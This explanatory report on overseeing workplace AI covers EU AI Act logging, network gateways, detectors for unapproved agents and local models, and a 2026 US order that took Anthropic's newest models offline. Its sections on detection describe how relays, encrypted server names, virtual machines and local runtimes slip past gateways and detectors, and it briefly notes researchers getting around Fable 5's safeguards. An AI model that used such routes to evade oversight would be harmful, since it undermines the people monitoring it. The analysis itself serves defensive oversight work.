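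It is less clear who counts as the provider. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the model's developer advertises the model for hiring, the developer is the provider of a high-risk system and the retailer is a deployer. If not, the retailer may have changed the system's purpose by using it for hiring. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on much heavier duties, including assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. The original developer must then help by supplying documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

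It is debatable whether one recruiter's improvised use of a system changes its purpose, or whether the purpose changes only if the company adopts the practice. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be particularly difficult to determine. The retailer's legal position might depend on the developer's sales brochure, which would not appear in any gateway log.

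A gateway that scanned the request could detect the CVs, but not what the recruiter did with the ranking. Reading all 200 applications and replacing eight of the model's choices looks like human oversight, but it produces the same traffic as copying the model's top 20 into an email.

Comparing the gateway's log with the retailer's recruitment log can sometimes show an inspector that nobody reviewed the model's ranking. If the ranking came back at 10.14 and the recruitment software sent 180 rejections at 10.21, the recruiter had an average of 2.3 seconds for each rejected candidate, which is too little time to review a CV. A two-day gap would not prove that a review took place, because the recruiter might not have read the CVs in that time. To prove a review, the retailer needs something the recruiter wrote down, such as her reasons for overruling the model.

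The usage record also leaves out the recruiter's instructions. "Prefer people who have managed a shop" and "prefer people under 40" would produce nearly the same entry, although the second would be age discrimination. A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities and may be entitled to an explanation of the decision. If the retailer kept only the usage record, it could say which model the recruiter had used, but not what she had asked it to do.

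### If the law governs uses and the gateway handles traffic

Defenders of the Act could object that this mismatch rules out gateways as a means of enforcement. Almost everything that makes the recruiter's conduct lawful or unlawful happened outside the network, in her reading of the CVs, the letters to applicants and the developer's marketing. On this view, a regulator who relied on gateways would in effect enforce a different law about approved models and forbidden words, and companies would learn to comply with that law instead. Similarly, American schools certified that they had filters, but the certificates did not show how well the filters worked.

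Supporters of gateways can reply that usage records give an inspector a place to start. Suppose a company declares that it does not use AI in recruitment, but its records show that 15 recruiters sent 6,000 very long requests in a month, mostly in the days after job advertisements closed. The inspector can tell whom to interview and which vacancies to ask about without reading any of the requests. If she had no records, she would have to rely on the declaration or on a complaint from an applicant, who may not know that a model was involved.

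This reply is sound as long as the inspector can ask questions. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise most deployers, can inspect companies on site. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authorities, including those held by deployers. The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office enter premises, copy records and question staff, but the Office has jurisdiction over a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A gateway log would be most useful to an inspector with powers like these, who could compare it with the recruitment software and then ask the recruiter what they did.

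However, companies have an incentive not to log carefully, because logs create evidence against them and a company without a gateway leaves an inspector much less to examine. Article 26 does not require a gateway, and a company could technically comply with the log rule by keeping whatever its recruitment tool happens to store. American securities law addresses this problem by penalising the failure to keep records. The EU could do something similar by specifying which facts about a high-risk use a deployer must be able to produce, such as the system, the user, the instructions and the reviewer's decision.

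A deployer also controls its own evidence, and could delete an unfavourable entry before an inspection. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose a "policy enforcement gateway" that would allow, alter or refuse each request, or pause it for a person to decide. It would log each decision in a chain where each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone checking the chain would notice a deleted entry. They cite a 2026 survey in which half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one working day.

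Nobody has built this system. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi reasoned about whether it would have caught three past incidents, and the decision time they claim, under a tenth of a second, is a target, not a measured result. PayPal's measurements suggest that simple checks could meet that target, but probably not all the analysis Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want to run on each request, such as comparing a model's answers with verified facts. The chained log would be a worthwhile addition to a gateway like PayPal's, but it would protect only what the gateway had recorded. The pause for a person to decide is less promising, because it would record that the recruiter clicked "approve", which an inspector could easily mistake for evidence that she had read the CVs.

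### Reading what staff type

The recruiter's instructions would be the most useful evidence, but keeping them would mean storing what staff type. The amended AI Act leaves the EU's rules on personal data and confidentiality of communications in force, and its six-month rule does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, says that logs of AI decisions about individuals are probably personal data, which seems right. The gateway would also hold second copies of the CVs of 200 people who did not agree to this.

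A usage record without text could satisfy both the AI Act and the French regulator's advice on how long to keep web filter logs. Storing every prompt would be much harder to reconcile with the regulator's advice against routinely keeping the content of requests.

Employees also have rights that limit how employers monitor them. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him for sending them. It reached this finding partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. An employer there that turned on prompt logging without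 consulting its works council could face a legal challenge, even if it did so to comply with the AI Act.

A gateway can also monitor workers without storing what they type. PayPal's gateway links each request to a named person, tracks what that person spends, and can email a digest to senior leaders when people below them cross a threshold. This is meant to control costs, but a manager could easily read the same figures as a measure of who is working hard or who cannot work without help.

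A gateway that uses AI to judge how staff behave may itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's design would learn each AI system's normal pattern of use and report deviations, which comes close to judging a worker's behaviour when only one person uses the system. They say that employees should know about the monitoring and that it should cover only AI-related interactions. Restricting it this way protects staff less each year, as more of their writing and searching goes through AI.

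An employer could avoid most of this conflict by storing text only for particular uses. PayPal sets its data protection rules separately for each registered application. A retailer could likewise register a CV-ranking tool, tell its recruiters and their representatives that the tool keeps their instructions, and store no text from anyone's general assistant. The log could refer to each CV by number instead of copying it, because the retailer's recruitment software already holds the CVs. Recruiters' instructions to such a tool are business decisions about other people, so they have a much weaker claim to privacy than an employee's question to a chatbot about how to answer a difficult email from her manager.

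The recruiter could still paste CVs into the general assistant. The gateway could scan for CVs there, direct her to the registered tool and discard the text. The scanner would also flag an employee polishing her own CV, so a dismissible warning would be more suitable than a block.

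## Detecting unapproved agents and local models on staff laptops

PayPal's gateway records every request its engineers send to it, but a program on a laptop can call a model without going through the gateway. A planner at a water utility might ask a chatbot for a forty-line script that reads maintenance logs, sends them to a model and runs whatever commands the model returns. The script would have no installer or product name, and no application catalogue would list it. *Detecting Shadow AI*, by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, describes and tests a program they built to look for such software on the laptop itself.

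The planner's script is an agent by their definition because a model directs its tools, in this case a command line. Commercial coding programs such as Claude Code also meet the definition. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to a resource such as a folder or a database. A server on the planner's laptop runs with her permissions, so it can open any file that she can.

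### Six routes to a model

The information a gateway can collect about the planner's script depends on how the script reaches its model. The table covers gateways that do not decrypt the traffic.

| Route | Example | What the gateway sees |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | OpenAI, Anthropic | The provider's domain |
| A cloud company that resells the model | Azure OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company's domain |
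| An aggregator, which resells many companies' models | OpenRouter | The aggregator's domain, whichever model answers |
| A host of open-weight models | Groq, Together AI | The host's domain, but not the model |
| A relay, a server that passes requests on to a provider | A private server running LiteLLM | A domain that may be on nobody's list |
| A local runtime, software that runs a model on the laptop | Ollama, LM Studio | Nothing |

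Most agents let the user change the route to a model by changing one setting. Canale and Soulis's catalogue of AI services has 184 entries, including 50 for model providers and 25 for aggregators, but only seven for relays. Anyone can set up a relay under any domain, so no list of relays will be complete.

Even on the easiest route, the gateway can detect a connection from a laptop but can't identify the program that opened it. An approved coding assistant and the planner's script look the same if both call the same provider. Decryption would help more than Canale and Soulis acknowledge. An agent's request usually includes a list of the tools the model may use and the result of the last command, so a gateway that decrypted the request could often distinguish an agent from a chat window. But the organisation would have to accept the security and privacy drawbacks of inspection, and some programs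 reject the gateway's certificate, which prevents decryption.

Researchers have also inferred the content and source of encrypted traffic from the size and timing of its packets, without decrypting it. In work that Canale and Soulis review, Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27 per cent of a chatbot's responses this way and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. Another study identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which model had produced the traffic. An employer using these methods would need equipment on the network path and a classifier trained for each model and agent, and would learn only the probability that a particular one was in use. Inferring the topic of an employee's chats is also nearly as intrusive as reading them.

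### Encrypted server names

Most of the table depends on the gateway reading the server name in a browser's opening message. In March 2026 the IETF published Encrypted Client Hello, its standard for hiding that name. A site that uses it publishes an encryption key in its DNS records. The browser encrypts the real opening message with that key and puts it inside an ordinary-looking message addressed to the company that hosts the site. The host's server decrypts the real message and connects the browser to the right site. The gateway can read only the host's name, so it can't tell apart sites that share a key.

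Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains for *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* and found that in February 2025, 8.2 per cent let browsers encrypt the name of the site they were connecting to. Cloudflare hosted 99.99 per cent of these domains. Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one connection a day with an encrypted name. There were roughly 180 million of these connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion that carried only a decoy. The decoy is a meaningless imitation of the encrypted message. Browsers add it so that a network that blocks anything resembling the message will also break ordinary browsing.

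The figures predate the final Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) standard, so use may have grown since. Chrome, Firefox and Edge support ECH, while Safari leaves it off by default. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not support it in early 2026. *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) counts ECH among the technologies that are hard to deploy, because it takes more than upgrading servers and browsers.

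An employer can largely avoid the problem on managed laptops. The standard suggests that administrators switch the feature off by policy or decrypt the connections. Private phones on the office Wi-Fi, like the pupils' own devices that Campling and colleagues describe, are a bigger problem because the gateway relied on the server name alone to identify their traffic. The gateway may still recognise a site from its address or from an unencrypted lookup. If the organisation's own name server answers the lookup, it can leave out the encryption key, and the browser will then send the site's name in plain text.

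Of the 150,778 domains that Hajda and colleagues tested in a browser, 8.9 per cent also exposed their name through an unprotected request to the same site, often to an address beginning with "www". Cloudflare turned the protection on by default only for customers on its free plan, so a small new chatbot is probably more likely to have it than a large provider. A gateway could block Cloudflare's shared name, as Russia has done, but that name covers more than a million domains, far more than an employer would accept blocking to stop a few chatbots.

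### An agent and its twin

The laptop is a better place to look than the gateway, because its operating system can identify which program opened each connection. Security software on the laptop often detects unknown programs by their behaviour. The planner's script keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but ordinary developer tools can behave similarly. For example, npm install, a common command for adding software packages, also downloads over an encrypted connection and runs scripts.

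Canale and Soulis turn this into a general argument. They define a program's behaviour as the processes it starts and the timing and volume of its connections, and its identities as the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same verdict on both, so if one is an agent and the other is not, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program.

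It is easy to write ordinary automation that looks like an agent. If the planner pointed her script at a public list of software packages instead of a model, its processes and connections would look the same. This does not rule out every behavioural method, because real agents and real automation differ in finer ways. For example, a model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow soon after the stream ends. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules and leave a detector that uses such timing to future work.

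Agent Detector uses both behaviour and identity to find agents. Once an hour it lists the laptop's connections and flags as a probable agent any program that has connected to a known model service and started a command line. It also checks installed software, settings that point to model services, and the ports that local runtimes use. It never reads prompts or the contents of files, and a typical scan takes about 0.15 seconds. When it finds an unapproved agent, it requires the user to acknowledge a notice but does not block anything.

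### Twelve synthetic agents on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on a single Windows laptop, Canale's own development machine. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that differed in programming language, provider and route. Most kept a connection to a real service open and sent a harmless instruction to a command line every five seconds. The agents used invalid keys, so no model answered them. Canale and Soulis also tested three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless programs. Of the harmless programs, three were counterparts of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one had inherited a setting that pointed to a model service.

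They compared their detector with three simpler ones. One looked for the names of known AI programs. Another flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted connection and had started a command line, and the third applied this rule to every program. They ran the whole set five times. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
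|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for script interpreters | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour rule for all programs | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behaviour rules wrongly flagged all three twins and npm install. On the laptop's real software, the wider rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop. The name-based detector scored zero because the agents had no product names, although it recognised the commercial agents installed on the laptop.

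Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and it found 11 when they repeated the test with administrator rights. They had also used the same set of programs to correct the detector, after one version wrongly flagged a harmless program and the next missed every agent whose provider shared its internet addresses with other sites. Every scan took place within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was freshest.

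The harmless set is also very small, at nine programs. Even if they were a fair sample of office software, a detector that wrongly flagged 28 per cent of such programs would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Far lower error rates would matter in use, because if 1 per cent of hourly scans on 1,000 laptops raised a false alarm, staff would get 80 mistaken notices in an eight-hour day.

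A test of this size is much better at revealing blind spots than at measuring error rates, because one missed agent shows that a method can miss agents of that kind. The detector missed a script that reached its model through an unknown relay, a script that had finished before the scan, and an agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the laptop). These results do not show how common such agents are among real staff.

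### One to five minutes

The detector has to identify the service behind each connection, but Windows gives it only a numerical address. Many model services share addresses with unrelated sites, so the detector checks which names the laptop has recently looked up. Windows deletes these records after a time that the service sets. Canale and Soulis connected synthetic agents to four such services and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes, and every agent stayed connected throughout. The detector could no longer identify the connections to Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq after two to five minutes. OpenAI's records last a minute at most, and in three attempts the detector could identify the connection for 55 seconds, for ten seconds and not at all.

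Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its API, so the detector can recognise those connections at any time. Whether an hourly scan catches the planner's script may therefore depend on which provider she chose. A regulator could help deployers by asking other large providers to reserve and publish addresses too. A gateway could use the same list to recognise those providers' traffic even when the server name is encrypted.

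Real agents also pause between calls. Canale and Soulis tested one that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at irregular intervals, or 38 per cent. If the planner ran such an agent for four hours, four hourly scans would have about an 85 per cent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.62⁴). With a provider that shares its addresses, a scan would also need to find a command line running at that moment, which happened in only four of the 40 scans. The chance over four hours then falls to about 34 per cent. A script that runs for a few seconds a day would probably go undetected for months.

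Continuous monitoring would catch more of these. Security software can log every program that starts and every domain name those programs look up, so a rule could flag any program that looked up a model service and then started a command line. Canale and Soulis did not test this. Continuous monitoring would also give the employer a much more detailed record of what each employee does.

### When the model is on the laptop

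The gateway captures the least information when the model itself is on the laptop. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB when each parameter is stored at four bits, or half a byte. Real files are somewhat larger because they keep some parameters at higher precision. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes using a four-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that takes up 17 GB, or about five bits per parameter.

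At 100 megabits a second, that file downloads in about 23 minutes. The gateway may log one very large transfer from a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and other software as well as models. The planner could then send the model ten thousand prompts without adding anything to the gateway's log. If she downloaded the file at home, the office gateway would not log the download either.

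Models small enough to run on a laptop are now good enough for much office work. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model that ran on a top-end MacBook Pro scored 10 on a general index of model ability in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. The 2026 model was a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a ban on DeepSeek that relied on blocking its domains would not stop staff from running it.

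In data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models running on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. If the lag has held, a computer with such a card can, in December 2026, run models as good as the best available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be longer, since developers often tune small models for the benchmarks. It estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of those open-weight models are too big for a laptop.

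Coding tests support the warning. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) compares Willison's Qwen model with Inkling 2 Mini, a 26-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines. Inkling wins on most published coding benchmarks, but it ranked lower in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code without editing any files. Speed is also a limit. At its default settings, Qwen took 21 minutes to produce one drawing for Willison, and most of that time went on reasoning. The 17 GB model file does not fit on an office laptop with 16 GB of memory, so for now staff with powerful machines, such as engineers and programmers, are the most likely to run such models.

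Smaller models arrive without anyone choosing to install them. Chrome can download Google's Gemini Nano and use it for tasks such as summarising a page. Apple's operating systems include a model of about three billion parameters, and Microsoft supplies one called Phi Silica with some Windows laptops. These models are much weaker than Qwen, but they can shorten an email or summarise a report. Their downloads come from the same companies that send ordinary software updates, so a gateway cannot easily block the models without blocking the updates. Administrators can control the models better through browser and operating system settings.

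Whether a local model is a problem depends on the rule. A claims handler who summarises a medical report with a model on her own laptop sends the report to nobody, which is better for the policyholder than sending it to an approved chatbot in another country. The gateway's failure to detect local models is therefore mostly harmless for rules about where data may go. But the EU's duties for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for, so they can apply when a recruiter ranks 200 CVs with a local model. She could reject 180 applicants based on that ranking, and the retailer would have no gateway record of the model's use to show an inspector.

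When an agent uses a local model, the gateway cannot see its exchanges with the model, but it can see the agent's requests to other websites and block some of them. Agent Detector found the synthetic agent of this kind in every run because the local model used Ollama's usual port. Agent Detector can miss a runtime on an unusual port.

### Agents that managers had not noticed

In the interviews with 27 Australian infrastructure operators, no manager had seen staff running unapproved agents, but data from developers' computers suggest that some managers had missed them. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server and 43 per cent ran two or more AI coding environments. Some of the servers were missing from the organisations' central inventories.

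As a rough estimate of the gap, suppose that each Australian operator employed five programmers, 135 in all, and that they installed MCP servers at a tenth of the vendor's rate, or about 5 per cent. The chance that none of them had one would be about one in a thousand (0.95¹³⁵). But the two sources measure different things, because some installed servers may be approved or unused. The vendor also sells tools for finding AI, and its customers probably write more software than a water utility does. Even so, the most likely explanation is that a few operators had agents on their laptops and nobody had looked there.

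The same vendor says security teams see roughly a third of the AI their organisations use. This figure is weaker evidence because it comes from customers of the vendor's own discovery product.

Agents can also leave new tools behind them. The planner might ask hers to write a script that checks the logs every night, and the script might call a model itself. Canale and Soulis model this by letting X be the number of unapproved tools in a given month, and A the number of employees who use an unapproved agent:

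X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

Here δ is the share of tools the organisation retires each month, φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, σ is the number of new tools each of those agents makes in a month, and ρ is the number each employee makes with an agent. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially.

With the model's illustrative figures, the organisation retires 5 per cent of unapproved tools a month and σφ is 0.10, so the stock grows by at least 5 per cent a month even without new users. Nobody has measured σ, so this exponential growth may never happen. The model is more useful for showing that finding and retiring tools would not be enough, because even if the organisation retired 15 per cent a month, the stock would level off at ten unapproved tools per employee.

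Lists of known products also go out of date. OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and read and write files, appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed their catalogue, so only the detector's general rules could find it. Microsoft's security software now detects it. A government that banned OpenClaw by name, as several did with DeepSeek, could not enforce the ban by blocking a model's domain. Users connect the agent to a model of their choice, so its requests look like those of any other program that calls the same provider. The ban would have to be enforced on the laptop, by removing the program or stopping it from starting.

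### Checking the gateway against the laptop

A gateway and a laptop detector miss different things, so an organisation learns more from using both. The table assumes a gateway that reads domains but not text.

| Kind of AI use | Gateway | Detector on a managed laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known agent calling a known provider | Sees the provider, but not the program | Usually finds it |
| Home-made script calling a known provider | Sees the provider, but not the program | Finds it if a scan coincides with its activity |
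| Script using an unknown relay | Sees an unfamiliar domain | Misses it unless a setting names the relay |
| Local model | Sees the download at most | Finds common runtimes |
| Agent in a virtual machine | Sees its connections | Misses it |
| Agent running in a provider's cloud | Sees the user's visit to the provider at most | Misses it |
| Anything on a private phone using mobile data | Misses it | Misses it |

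The comparison can also expose gaps in the gateway's log. If the detector finds a program connected to Anthropic, but the gateway has no record of that laptop contacting Anthropic, that traffic is bypassing the gateway. An empty gateway log doesn't show whether the gateway missed anything. Agent Detector, however, writes a summary after every scan, even when it finds nothing, so missing summaries show that somebody has removed it or that it has stopped working. Its reports also list what each scan could not read.

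Collecting the names of tools is much less intrusive than decrypting staff's web traffic, but it is still monitoring, because hourly findings together show when the planner works with her agent. Canale and Soulis point out that French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the works council and inform employees before introducing such a tool. The notice on the planner's screen does not replace either step. Microsoft's software, by contrast, looks for agents without notifying the user, so the planner could keep breaking a policy she had never heard of.

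Canale and Soulis inform users instead of blocking the agents because they assume that most people who run unapproved agents mean well. That seems right for the planner, who may not know that her script breaks a rule. Their notice reappears after every hourly scan until she removes the agent, so she will probably stop paying attention to it. Her click is also weak proof that she read the policy, because any program running under her account, including her agent, could record the same acknowledgement.

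## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

An employer's scans may take months to find a script on a planner's laptop that calls an AI model. The company that runs the model can stop that script, and every other program that uses the model, by switching the model off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them.

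### Under five hours

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Commerce acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, and contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9.58 p.m. and was unavailable a minute later, four hours and 38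 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic could act this fast because no customer has a copy of the model. Every request, whether from the chat site, a phone app or a company's software, goes to servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so customers did not have to do anything. Services that pass requests on to Anthropic also withdrew the model. Vercel suspended Fable 5 for all users of the AI gateway it rents to other companies, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

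The withdrawal also affected people the government had no evident reason to worry about. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider typically knows a subscriber's email address, payment card and internet address. The internet address suggests where the connection comes from, which is a poor guide to citizenship. Judged by location, a Canadian engineer working in San Jose would appear American, and an American on holiday in Spain would appear foreign.

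Checking passports would not have been enough to identify foreign persons either. Export rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so an engineer with a Canadian passport and a green card could keep using Fable 5. The problem was worse for business customers, because their software identifies itself with a key that belongs to the company, and one key may serve a thousand employees or a product with its own customers.

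Anthropic could have blocked only connections from abroad, but that would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreign nationals in the United States. If Fable 5 had a million users in the United States and 3 per cent of them were foreign nationals (both figures are invented), such a block would have left 30,000 people with forbidden access. WorldCom had blocked sites for all its customers, not just those in Pennsylvania, for much the same reason.

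Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. A complete shutdown gave customers a reason to complain to the government. But the order took effect at once, and misjudging even one user would have put Anthropic in breach, so any cautious company would probably have done the same.

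### Whether a prompt is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to semiconductor makers about particular buyers in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was new. Customers could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

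Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the second concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreign persons regardless of country.

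Both grounds assume that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer. Under US export law, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States is treated as exporting it to the engineer's home country. This is called a "deemed export", and it occurs only if the company releases the technology itself.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 does not release the model's weights, design or source code, because the user never sees them. The Commerce Department had already said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power.

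Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay answers that programmers can likewise sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover finished programs. The essay's argument is stronger under the current text, although distillation is a good reason for Congress to change it.

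Members of Congress also questioned the order in a letter of 18 June, calling it a significant new use of export powers with consequences well beyond one model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official who runs export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

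Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its development team includes Canadians working from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statutes and asked the judge to cancel it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. That ended the harm Legion wanted the court to stop, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether a prompt is an export.

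### If employers had applied the rule

Employers could have identified which of their users the order covered, which Anthropic could not do. American employers must already record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or another person with permission to work. A firm with a gateway like PayPal's could have used these records to block Fable 5 only for staff in the last group. In a firm of 1,000 people with 60 in that group (again, invented figures), the other 940 would have kept access to the model, which the order did not forbid them to use.

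Such a rule would have affected many parts of a firm's software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool, automated agent and supplier that might call the two models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Even a gateway like PayPal's does not identify who is using a business application, so the application itself would have had to check.

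Staff could also have shared answers with each other. An American engineer, for example, might run a Canadian colleague's prompt and email back the result. If the order controlled only access to the model, the email was probably lawful. But the Harvard essay mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, in which case the email would be an export.

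It is hard to see who would have checked that firms had excluded their foreign staff. Anthropic can't tell an honest firm's requests from a careless one's, because they carry a company key that doesn't identify the user. It could have asked each customer to certify the exclusion, but a signature proves little, as American schools' filter certificates show. An inspector from Commerce could have compared a firm's personnel records with its gateway log. That would be quick where the log names each user but useless where staff share a key, and Commerce would have had to inspect thousands of firms instead of one provider.

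Employers would also have had little reason to be strict, since the model was useful to them and they would not have borne the losses from an attack on someone else's network. Penalties could give them a reason, as they did for the banks, but only if employers expected inspections.

Employers could have handled only part of the order. Many people pay for Claude themselves, and Commerce has little power over a foreign company's staff policies. Anthropic would still have had to close those accounts and then make an exception for American organisations that vouched for their staff. That exception would have done little for Legion's Canadian developers, because the order plainly covered foreign nationals working abroad.

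### The terms of return

When the Commerce Department first relaxed the order, it made nationality irrelevant for staff at approved organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees". Anthropic's own foreign staff got the same exemption. Anthropic can easily apply such a rule because it knows which organisation holds each account, and nobody had to test whether employers could sort their staff by nationality.

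Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a group of American organisations that the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests.

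Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards with a new filter, which also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that must record which model did a piece of work therefore needs to log the model that answered as well as the one its staff chose.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious misuse quickly and to set aside computing power for joint research. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic wants them replaced by laws that apply equally to every leading developer. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it had accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as they used a fair and open process set out in statute.

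OpenAI agreed to a milder version of the same control before releasing its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, it said that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily offer the model only to customers the government had approved. A limited release avoids the disruption of a recall because no customer has yet built anything on the model.

### Controls where the model runs

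The off-switch is one of several controls available to whoever runs a model's servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues 20 such controls, rates how ready each is for use, and finds that companies already sell the basic technology for 15. The ratings come mostly from one person's reading of documents that four large vendors published, so they are better evidence that the controls exist than that they work well. A second reader re-rated seven of the controls and gave five the same rating.

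Ansari also tests each control against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (such as a user or a company that modifies the model) with three levels of skill. The table shows the results for the controls most relevant to the June order. Where the numbers add up to less than 12, the control does not apply to the remaining cases.

| Control | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | What it could have done in June |
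|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing requests to an account | 2 | 2 | 2 | Identify the customer, but not each user's nationality |
| Access for approved customers only | 3 | 2 | 1 | Admit listed organisations, as Commerce later did |
| Limits by country | 2 | 2 | 2 | Stop users abroad, but not foreign nationals in America |
| Off-switch | 2 | 5 | 2 | Stop everybody |

Country limits can apply to where people use a model or to where it runs. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where people may use its service. Anthropic has a setting that lets customers keep computing in the United States, but this doesn't restrict who can use the model. Neither the list nor the setting would have enforced the June order.

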